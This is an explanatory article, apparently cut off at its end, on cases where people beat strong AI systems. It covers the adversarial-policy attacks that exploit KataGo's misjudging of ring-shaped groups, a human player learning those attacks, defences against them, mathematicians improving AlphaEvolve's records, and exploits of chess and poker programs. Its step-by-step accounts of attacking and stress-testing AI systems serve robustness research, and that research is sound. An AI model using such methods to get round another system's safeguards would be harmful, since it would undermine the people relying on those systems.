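# Human contributions that beat strong AI systems: the record and the forecast

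## What it means for a person to beat a strong AI system

AI systems now outplay the best people at chess and Go and have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But people have occasionally found things these systems missed, such as a strategy that beats a champion program or a mathematical construction that improves on a machine's record. How valuable these contributions are, and how long people keep making them after machines pull ahead, depends on what counts as a contribution.

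Kellin Pelrine, a Go player one level below the top amateur ranking, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the online server KGS, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. Pelrine had learned the winning plan from the games of another program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues built that program for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) solely to beat the Go engine KataGo.

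On 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and improves computer programs, had raised the record in a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Eight days later Robert Gerbicz, a Hungarian mathematician and developer according to Prime-Wiki, raised it to 1.173050 in a paper of about four pages, *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)* (2025).

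A person beat an AI system in both the Go and mathematical cases, but the credit is divided differently. In Go, a machine found the weakness and a person, Pelrine, learned to exploit it. In the mathematical case, a machine set the record and a person worked out how to beat it. The Financial Times, which broke the Go story, reported that "another computer" had identified the flaw, but Vice's headline, *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, omitted this. "Amateur" also slightly understates Pelrine's expertise, since he was the Go expert on the research team.

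### Strong systems, systems alone and teams

A strong AI system is one that, at the time, matched or beat the best unaided people on the task's usual measure. (In philosophy, "strong AI" instead means a machine with a mind.) The usual measure is nearly always an average. KataGo is strong because of its results against ordinary strong opponents, and it was still strong after it lost to Pelrine. The losses revealed a blind spot, a class of situations that a system reliably misjudges although it is strong on average. An exploit is a repeatable way of steering a system into a blind spot.

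For an open mathematical problem, the standard is the best value anyone has proved, which can be oddly low. AlphaEvolve's 1.1584 beat every result people had published, so the system counts as strong on that problem. But the human record dated from 2007, and it is hard to know how many people had seriously tried to improve it since. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who worked on a later trial of AlphaEvolve across 67 problems, conceded in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

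AI alone means the same system working with no human choice during the task, and it is the baseline that a human contribution has to beat. In games this baseline is easy to get by leaving the engine to play, but in research it is much less clear. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) divides AI involvement in mathematical work into five levels, from none at all to autonomous research, and allows that one project may use different levels for different tasks. People also make choices before the machine starts. For some of the problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the full account of that later trial, the researchers first had to reduce an infinite space of candidates to a finite one. They also expected that better prompting and set-up could improve some of their records. The score for "AI alone" on such problems therefore depends on the set-up.

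A human–AI team, which chess players call a centaur, is a person and an AI system producing one result together. Pelrine was not part of such a team during the games, because he played without the program that had taught him the plan. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) calls this arrangement "diachronic coupling", in which a machine adds to a person's competence beforehand and the person then decides without it.

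### Better than the person, or better than both

Suppose a team does well. There are two things one might mean by that. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Synergy means that it does better than the person alone and the AI alone, and the size of the synergy is:

synergy = team score − max(person's score, AI's score)

Augmentation and synergy can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A doctor and an AI system each judge whether 100 X-rays show a fracture. The doctor alone gets 60 right and the AI alone gets 85. When the doctor sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision, the team gets 78. Augmentation is 78 − 60 = 18, so the AI helped the doctor a great deal. Synergy is 78 − 85 = −7, so the patients would have been better served by the AI alone.

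The doctor's overrulings account for the seven fewer correct answers. Say the doctor overruled the AI 17 times, correcting 5 wrong answers and changing 12 right answers to wrong ones. The total is then 85 + 5 − 12 = 78. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call these two kinds of intervention corrective and detrimental overriding. Because the AI was right 85 times, the doctor could improve only 15 answers but could make 85 worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi call a person in this position an "asymmetric error channel", and the asymmetry grows as the AI improves.

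The team could still have done better than 85. Suppose the doctor's 60 correct readings included 9 of the 15 cases that the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would then have scored 85 + 9 = 94. If the AI had instead been right on all 60 of the doctor's correct cases, choosing between the two answers could not have beaten 85. Complementarity means that the person and the AI err on different cases, which makes synergy possible. Similar overall accuracy does not guarantee complementarity. In the experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), the AI's errors coincided with people's much more on Amazon book reviews than on the other tasks, and the gains from AI help were smaller too.

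Terminology varies, which causes some confusion. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) use "complementarity" for the achieved result of a team beating both its members, and note that other researchers call this synergy. They also point out that the criterion is purely relative, so two very poor performers can meet it by being slightly less bad together, and that it ignores how much time and effort the improvement takes. Synergy with a mediocre AI system is therefore little evidence about strong ones.

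Teams of people and AI commonly outperform the person alone (augmentation), but not the better of the person and the AI (synergy). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell short of the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, found the same pattern in 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI.

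The second figure in *AutoAnalysis* rests on far less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects came with a score for the AI alone. More than nine in ten of these comparisons therefore could not show whether there was synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the 171 may also come from unusual experiments. Still, a study that reports only that people did better with AI omits the AI's own score, which readers need to tell whether those people beat the AI alone.

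### Four kinds of human contribution

The formula works for a team, but not for Pelrine, who was playing against the machine, and only awkwardly for Gerbicz. Human contributions come in at least four kinds, and each needs its own comparison.

One way to beat a strong AI system is to find an exploit. The person succeeds if, using the exploit, they win far more often than equally skilled people who lack it, over enough games to rule out luck and with the system at full strength. To get credit for discovering the exploit, they must also have found it before any machine search did. This condition matters in the case of KataGo, which had been in public use since 2019, with professionals among its users. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before their program did.

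Carrying out an exploit that a machine found is a lesser achievement, but still a real one. The natural comparison is between the same person's results before and after studying the machine's games. An amateur normally has almost no chance against a superhuman engine, so 14 wins in 15 games leave little doubt that the studying made the difference. The wins are evidence that a person can understand the weakness and exploit it unaided during a game, but not that people would have found it without the machine.

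The clearest way for a person to beat an AI system seems to be to improve a result the AI produced, at least in mathematics, where a proof can establish that the new result is better. AlphaEvolve, searching without constraints, reached 1.1584. Gerbicz modified the method behind the 2007 record, ran it at an enormously larger size and reached 1.173050, and *Sums and differences of sets* (Zheng, 2025) then raised this slightly to 1.173077. It is harder to judge what AlphaEvolve would have reached with the same further effort and the same hint. Running it again with the 2007 method supplied would be the fair test of how much the human idea was worth.

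"Beating" may also not be the right word for this. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had collaborated on AlphaEvolve's result, warned against sorting the episode into winners and losers. In Tao's view, such a system is good for scanning many problems to find places where the literature could be improved, which human experts can then study in depth. On that reading, the machine's record helped bring about the human one, and Gerbicz's paper does open with DeepMind's announcement.

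The remaining kind is choosing or judging among options inside a team, as a centaur player does when two sources recommend different moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) distinguishes two jobs that the human player does at once: forming an opinion about the best move, and estimating whose opinion to trust in this position. Someone who is poor at the first job could still be useful at the second. The synergy formula applies here, and it requires scores for the person, the AI and the team. It also helps to compare the team's result with that of a random choice between the same options, because this separates good judgement from the effect of mixing two players.

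### What makes a case hard to read

Any collection of such cases has a selection problem: people report successes and mostly keep quiet about failures. Tao has described the bias for AI tools, whose users have little incentive to announce that a system made no progress on an open problem. A database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven shows what the missing denominator can do. It tracks attempts by AI systems on the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* the success rate was one to two percent, at a time when single successes were going viral. (That rate belongs to the models of the day and is no guide to current ones.)

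Publication bias also makes people look more successful against AI systems than they are. At least one decent record of an AI system's results includes its failures. Across the 67 problems in the later AlphaEvolve trial, the system improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. A comparable record for people would have to count those who tried to improve on the 23 new results and gave up, but hardly anyone has a reason to publish that. If 200 people try and two succeed, the literature will probably include only the two successes.

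Selection affects some conclusions more than others. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a blind spot or a better construction exists, but it cannot be used to estimate the odds that the next person who looks will find anything. Selection also makes dates less reliable. The contribution period is the time between AI alone passing the best people at a task and the last documented case of a person improving on AI alone. The recorded period ends when the reports stop, which may happen because people can no longer contribute or because they have lost interest in trying.

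The person and the AI system often have very different amounts of time and computing power. Pelrine could study KataGo's weakness at leisure, while the program he faced stayed fixed and could not adapt to him. In the 67-problem trial, AlphaEvolve's users needed a day or two for results that might have taken an expert months, so a person who later does better may have spent longer. Sometimes the person needs very little computing time. Gerbicz's first search passed AlphaEvolve's value in under a second on one processor core (the exact check of the final record took about 15 hours), which suggests that the system lacked the right method rather than computing power.

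The person may also have had AI help. *Large solution-free sets via combinatorial degenerations* (2026) reports that its authors used AlphaEvolve for computer searches and ChatGPT for literature searches, checking calculations and proofreading, but that the ideas and proofs were their own. Readers have to take that division on trust, and many papers are less specific. Scientific American's headline *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* credits Liam Price, but ChatGPT supplied the proof, so this is an AI result.

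An AI that lost to a person may have changed since. KataGo's developers began adding positions from the exploit to its training in December 2022, so any win rate against KataGo applies only to the version tested. Vaccaro and colleagues built *AutoAnalysis* to update itself partly because findings about earlier systems may not hold for newer ones.

These problems affect some kinds of evidence more than others. In attack experiments and head-to-head tests, researchers can keep the opponent the same and count every attempt. Public matches and centaur chess tournaments also leave complete scores, but nobody designed them as experiments. Case reports from mathematics are the most open to selection bias, while crowd projects and blind contests in biology are rather less open to it. Experiments on human-AI teams can measure synergy directly if they also test the AI alone, and theoretical work addresses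 when a weaker partner could help a stronger one at all.

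## Attack experiments on Go engines

Anyone can download KataGo and play it thousands of times under the same conditions, so Go is the best-measured case of a strong AI system losing to a much weaker player. Readers who know a little about the game can easily follow the losses.

### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group and removes it from the board by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe from capture, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. When two groups surround each other, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured first, so players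 count liberties constantly.

In a ring-shaped (or cyclic) group, the stones form a closed loop, usually around some enemy stones. It follows the same rules as any other group, so the opponent captures it by filling its liberties. Large rings that are not already safe are rare. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that they occur in probably fewer than one game in a thousand, in a comment on the 2023 LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

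### How KataGo learns and searches

KataGo is an engine, a program that plays a board game by searching ahead and evaluating positions. A neural network does the evaluating. For any position it outputs a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). A search then builds a tree of continuations, adding one position at a time. To choose where to add, it starts from the current position and, on KataGo's turns, follows the move with the highest

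average value + α × policy probability × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here N is the number of positions in the tree at and below the current one, n is the number of those that follow this move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has hardly tried. Go programmers measure search in visits, the number of positions an engine examines before each move. More visits mean stronger play, but they correct a wrong evaluation only if the search looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences.

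KataGo learns by self-play, from games against copies of itself. Training shifts its policy towards the moves that the search preferred and its value estimates towards the actual results. The network therefore gets much practice on the kinds of position KataGo tends to produce and very little on others.

The engine version that Wang and colleagues attacked plays extremely well on average. They estimate that it passes the best human players at about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put it about 650 rating points above the world's top-ranked player, who would expect to win about one game in 40 against it.

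### Training a program to beat one opponent

Computing perfect play in Go is infeasible, so KataGo had to have weaknesses. It was unclear whether anyone could find them with far fewer resources than building a better engine would take.

Wang and colleagues froze one version of KataGo and trained a second, much smaller network, the adversary, on games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. When the adversary's search reached KataGo's turn, it drew the move from KataGo's policy instead of assuming an opponent like itself. A network that starts from random weights loses almost every game to a strong engine, so the researchers first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold,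 they switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search visits per move.

The first attack took about 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A GPU-day is one day's work by a single graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100. The attack won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. KataGo passed when its own estimate put it more than 130 points ahead on average. The adversary then passed too and won on the count, because it still had a few stones in what looked like KataGo's territory, and under computer scoring rules that territory no longer counted.

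The pass attack can look like a technicality, because two human players would have agreed that those stones were dead and removed them. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. The attack is still weak. It failed once KataGo had 32 visits per move and lost every game against a version that the researchers had programmed not to pass early.

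They then repeated the procedure on the patched KataGo, and the adversary learned to capture rings. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what they estimated KataGo's own training took. Using 600 visits per move, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. (With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.) More search helps KataGo, but slowly. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions where it had one last chance to avoid losing, and it chose a losing move in all five.

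One game analysed in detail shows how the attack works. The adversary plays poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary begins building a small group that would normally be considered dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounds the ring in turn, over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had been playing for a few months might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

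The adversary is a very bad Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the paper's authors, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. When the team put it on the KGS server for a month, it played over 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the adversary. This circle is the best evidence that the researchers found a blind spot in KataGo rather than trained a stronger engine.

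### Why rings fool the network

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer gives a point on the board information only from its immediate neighbours. A natural way for it to count liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. A stone might receive a total of 3 from its east side, add 1 liberty of its own and pass 4 to the west. This gives the right answer on a chain with two ends. On a ring, the total can travel past its starting point and include the same liberties two or three times, so a group about to be captured looks very safe. A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, and with so few rings in the training games, there was little pressure to learn one.

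Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. In its favour, KataGo's misjudgement often disappears when changing a stone or two breaks the ring without affecting the tactical situation. Wang and colleagues made such changes while recording activity inside the network, and found the clearest differences in a few of the 256 channels of one layer. These same channels had changed most in a later version of KataGo trained on ring positions.

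Other engines share the flaw. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), both at superhuman settings. It had not been retrained and still modelled its opponent as KataGo. Those rates are low but remarkable for a beginner-level program. Tony Wang calculated in the comments on the LessWrong post that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world number one would rank in the top 250.

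### What people did with the exploit

Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned a method from the adversary's games that is short enough to teach. The player builds a small group and lets the engine surround it, then surrounds the surrounding stones and closes off their escape before the engine's evaluation reflects the threat. Meanwhile, the player holds enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

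According to FAR AI, he lost one of his 15 games on KGS against a KataGo variant with no connection to the team. He captured the ring in that game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the bot after giving it three, five and nine free stones at the start. With a nine-stone advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and took 6 of 9 games from Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt.

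Commenters under the LessWrong post disagreed about how much of this should count as a human achievement. One compared the attack to ordinary chess preparation, arguing that nobody says the computer beat Magnus Carlsen when a player studies his games with a computer, learns a refutation of one of his openings and wins with it. Another replied that the credit would be much less clear if the player had unlimited access to a simulation of Carlsen and millions of training games against it.

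The researchers learned of the weakness involving rings only after the adversary had learned to exploit it, but people did more than carry out the attack. The project began with a board position that team member Michael Dennis constructed by hand. Black can win it with a simple rule: connect two groups whenever White plays between them, and otherwise connect any two others. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40% of the time. The position could hardly arise in a real game, so it was no use as an exploit, but it suggested that a superhuman engine could fail at something trivial. People also blocked the pass attack and restarted the training, because the adversary might well have kept winning by passing otherwise.

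Pelrine may have understood the weakness more generally than the adversary, the program he learned it from. He won six of his nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, while the adversary won 6.1% against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits. The comparison is rough because the visit counts differ, nine games is a very small sample, and Pelrine is a far better all-round player than the adversary. Still, it is consistent with him having learned a principle (engines overrate rings) that he could adapt to a new opponent, while the adversary's play was fitted closely to KataGo.

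People had also found weaknesses in Go engines before this, and Wang and colleagues list several, drawing largely on conversations with Wu:

- **Ladders.** In this beginner's tactic one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome depends on stones far away. Engines misread ladders even with thousands of visits, so Wu gave KataGo a separate hand-written ladder reader.
- **Large groups about to be captured.** Engines occasionally overlooked these, and hand-written code that counts liberties reduced the problem.
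- **The Flying Dagger.** This is an extremely complicated opening sequence in one corner. Wu added a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training.
- **Mirror Go.** One player copies the other's moves across the diagonal. It sometimes wins, but not consistently.

None of these gave people a dependable way to beat a top engine. The ring attack works against engines that use a lot of search, wins consistently, and does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. Wang and colleagues know of no earlier weakness with all three properties. On this evidence, people can notice that an engine is bad at something, but it took an automated search to turn such a flaw into a reliable win.

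### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing this weakness and trained new attacks against each defended engine. If developers could fix the weakness in a week, it would be little evidence of how long people can keep beating engines.

The most direct remedy was to add ring positions to KataGo's training, which Wu began doing in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions he had selected by hand, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 was winning almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

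Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with later versions of KataGo. They trained a ring attack against the December 2023 network, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They also found a new "gift attack", in which KataGo offers two stones for capture, apparently to take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a dead enemy group comes back to life. Even without that rule, KataGo would gain nothing from the exchange. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift attack's from 91% to zero. The researchers then trained another adversary, which makes larger, oblong rings, and it beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

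The second defence automated the contest. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained partly on games against the latest adversary until it won, and then the adversary trained until it could win again or reached the round's computing limit. The defended KataGo lost a modest amount of ordinary strength and became good at beating every adversary it had met, but not new ones. The ninth-round adversary, which KataGo had never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A separate attack, trained without any of the intermediate versions, used 5% as much computing as the defender and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The training therefore narrowed the weakness, at least for attacks that started from scratch.

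For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which information can pass directly between any two parts of the board. This should have removed the weakness if its only cause was passing totals between neighbours. They trained the new engine entirely on its own games, to roughly the level of a top professional, but a retrained ring attack still beat it 78% of the time. Even the original adversary, which had never played against such a network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

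The following figures come from Tseng and colleagues. The last column gives the attack's total training cost as a share of its target's.

| Target | Attack | Target's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
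| KataGo, May 2023, added positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, added positions | Large-ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, added positions | Large-ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
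| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The original attack is listed at 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The 467% for the transformer mostly reflects how compute was counted rather than how well the transformer resisted the attack. The transformer's training took only 563 GPU-days, while the attack's total includes all the compute used earlier to attack KataGo. Adapting the attack to the transformer took 409 GPU-days.

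With the network type largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. An engine that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits has little reason to explore odd positions and may settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would cope. Wu had attributed the weakness to both the convolutional network and the scarcity of rings in the training games, and their result counts against only the first. Wu had written that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

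*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports one encouraging sign, that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore work eventually, if someone could produce the attacks with less computing.

### People against the defended engines

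Pelrine also tried the new attacks by hand, again after studying game records and without help during play, but his results were much more mixed than in 2023. Against the December 2023 network, he managed the gift attack at one visit per move, which is almost no search, and failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The attack works only if the engine searches the gift move just enough to play it but not enough to find what follows, and a person seems unable to maintain that balance over a whole board.

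Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits to win by copying the ring attack designed for that network. In the winning game, his decisive threat against the ring also served another purpose, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger. The adversary does not seem to use this double threat, so it was apparently Pelrine's own addition. The large-ring attack was easier, and he beat the December 2023 network with it on his third attempt at 4,096 visits. The vision transformer was the easiest target, even at 65,536 visits.

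The transformer also lost a game to a person who had no machine-made attack. The researchers had hired two professionals to help measure its strength, and it won two of the three games. In the other, Ryan Li, a four-dan professional, played the Flying Dagger opening, got well ahead when the engine mishandled it, and won. The team had not included Wu's collection of variations in the engine's training. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the next game and lost. One fast game proves little about playing strength, but Li beat a top-level engine by using a weakness that players already knew.

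### Are Go engines superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that a strong amateur with the right preparation could beat the best Go engine of the time. This reopened the question of whether humans or engines were better at Go, which most people had considered settled when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Critics in the comments called the argument misleading because a program trained at great expense against KataGo had found the amateur's strategy.

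Wu joined the discussion but did not argue about the word "superhuman". He mainly responded to the post's suggestion that rings could not fully explain the problem, defending the explanation based on double counting. He had also tested positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all of them misjudged rings just as badly. This weakened one easy reply to the post, that the problem was peculiar to KataGo.

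Much of the disagreement over whether Go engines are "superhuman" goes away once the word is defined. By rating, the usual measure, KataGo remains far above any person, although rating estimates assume that a player who beats the champion also beats everyone the champion beats, and the adversary breaks this assumption. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter test called human robustness. Suppose an all-knowing observer could choose some of the engine's turns for a person of ordinary skill to play instead. The engine fails if that person would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. Every engine they tested fails, because an amateur can stop the ring attacks virtually every time by capturing the small group inside the ring.

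Defending against a ring attack is an extreme case of complementarity between humans and AI. KataGo plus an amateur would do far better than KataGo alone, provided the amateur knew when to step in. KataGo's estimated chance of winning would not help with that, because it stays near 100% until the game is lost. But someone who knew about rings could watch for them with very little skill at Go.

The contribution period in Go is therefore at least eight years, from AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 to Pelrine's win with the large-ring attack, which the researchers developed against the network of May 2024. The current situation is less clear. KataGo began releasing stronger networks of a larger type that same month, and Tseng and colleagues did not test them because they would have had to rework their software. The reported wins against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt date from 2023. If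 the earlier pattern has held, the attacks of 2024 would mostly fail against the KataGo of 2026, and a newly trained attack would succeed. That is a guess from three rounds of added positions, and a larger network with two more years of training could have broken the pattern.

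## Public matches and constructed positions in games

Public matches lack the repetition of the Go experiments, but they test whether people can find an AI system's weaknesses without a trained program to learn from, which those experiments could not test. In most of the matches below, people did so, often during play.

### Closed positions in chess

Chess players looked for ways to beat computers long before engines became unbeatable. A traditional engine searches a certain number of moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a formula that counts factors such as pieces, king safety and pawn structure. If the formula does not reflect a danger, the engine misses it until it comes within the search. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Anti-computer play exploits it by locking the pawns together, avoiding exchanges and preparing a plan that takes many moves. If the engine searches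 ten moves ahead and the plan needs sixteen, the player gets six moves of preparation before the engine detects the plan.

Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, tried this against the engine Deep Fritz 7 in an eight-game match in October 2002. He won games 2 and 3 by playing conservatively for a long-term advantage. He then lost game 5 through a blunder and game 6 after sacrificing a piece for an attack, which is risky against a machine that defends so accurately. The match ended 4–4. Garry Kasparov had less success in 1997, when he played unusual openings against IBM's Deep Blue to get it away from its stored opening moves. The openings also took him away from his own style, and he lost the match.

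By 2008 engines were clearly stronger than people, but people could still beat them in closed positions. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, won a three-minute game on the Internet Chess Club against Rybka, one of the strongest engines. Nakamura closed the position and shuffled his pieces back and forth. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka's formula scored its own position as better, so it opened the position to avoid a draw, and lost. One blitz game proves that the weakness existed, but not that Nakamura could have used it to win a match.

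Better evaluation removed most of this advantage. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) explains that the chess knowledge of the people who wrote the formula had limited the engines. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero instead learned to evaluate positions from self-play. Stockfish, the leading traditional engine, later added a neural network. These engines play slow positions at least as well as people.

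A grandmaster can still beat a top engine that starts with fewer pieces. David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in 2020 when it began every game without a knight. But these games measure how large a head start a person needs, and the person can win even if the engine has no blind spot. An extra knight is also less of an advantage than it was, since versions of Leela trained specially for such games have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight.

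### Move 78

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Lee was one of the world's best players, with 18 international titles. He lost the first three games and won the fourth on 13 March (Fortune, 2016).

The turning point of the game was Lee's move 78, in the centre of the board. Google DeepMind puts the chance that a player would choose it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search, like KataGo's, concentrated on moves with a high policy probability, so it had probably barely examined the positions that would follow. AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was the losing mistake, so move 78 did not win by force. The program's estimate of its chances stayed high for several more moves. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had become confused on move 87 (reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts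 AI*, 2016).

Programs can also find such unlikely moves. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 was just as unlikely as Lee's, and it helped the program win. Lee's contribution was to find a move that this program was not prepared for, under match conditions and without access to its evaluations.

An explanation by David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, anticipated the later work on KataGo. beSUCCESS quotes him as saying that self-play leaves AlphaGo with "holes in its knowledge", that internal testing has trouble finding them, and that a strong player might be able to push the program into one. Lee did this once, with move 78, but the move was not a repeatable exploit, since AlphaGo won game 5. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes that game, which lasted 280 moves, as close until the very end.

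DeepMind's Aja Huang told an audience in the Netherlands in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness, according to an account published by O'Reilly. A later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. Three games against one person were probably too few to show whether other weaknesses remained, and the ring attacks on later engines suggest that they did.

### How a poker program misreads a bet

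Poker programs' blind spots are easier to explain than Go programs' because they come from a shortcut that programmers chose deliberately. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, the players share up to five public cards, and there are four rounds of betting. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet), or raise. "No-limit" means players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

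This freedom makes the game enormous. A solver is a program that computes a near-unbeatable strategy for a simplified version of a game, and in poker the simplification usually works like this:

1. The programmers choose a short list of bet sizes, such as the size of the pot and all of a player's chips.
2. The solver computes a strategy for a game in which no other bets exist.
3. In a real game, an opponent bets an amount that is not on the list, and the program rounds it to a size that is.
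4. The program gives the answer it computed for the rounded bet, although the real bet offers different odds.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips in the last round and the program reads every bet from 50 to 150 as a bet of 100. Its opponent has either a certain winner or a worthless hand. If a defender calls a bet of b chips into a pot of P with probability

P / (P + b)

then a bluff breaks even on average. For a bet of 100, the program should call half the time, and it does.

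The opponent now bets 50 with a worthless hand. The program should call two times in three, but it still calls half the time. The bluff wins 100 chips half the time and loses 50 the other half, for an average profit of 25 chips instead of zero. The opponent bets 150 with a certain winner. The program should call only 40% of the time, but again it calls half the time, and the opponent collects 100 + 0.5 × 150 = 175 chips on average instead of 160. A human defender would soon notice that the big bets always came with good hands, but the program can't distinguish the two bets because it rounds them to the same size.

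Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron make the same point in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, with bets of half the pot and one and a half times the pot. They argue that rounding is so dangerous because an opponent can exploit it knowing only which bets the program treats alike, without knowing the program's strategy. They developed a method that could estimate which bets these were with high accuracy within 100 hands. To reduce the danger, they rounded bets at random, with nearer sizes more likely to be chosen.

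### Claudico and Libratus

Four of the best specialists in this form of poker, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Bjorn Li, played Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, at a Pittsburgh casino from 24 April to 8 May 2015. They played 80,000 hands in all. To reduce the effect of luck, pairs of players played the same hands with the cards swapped, so each player held the cards that Claudico held against the other.

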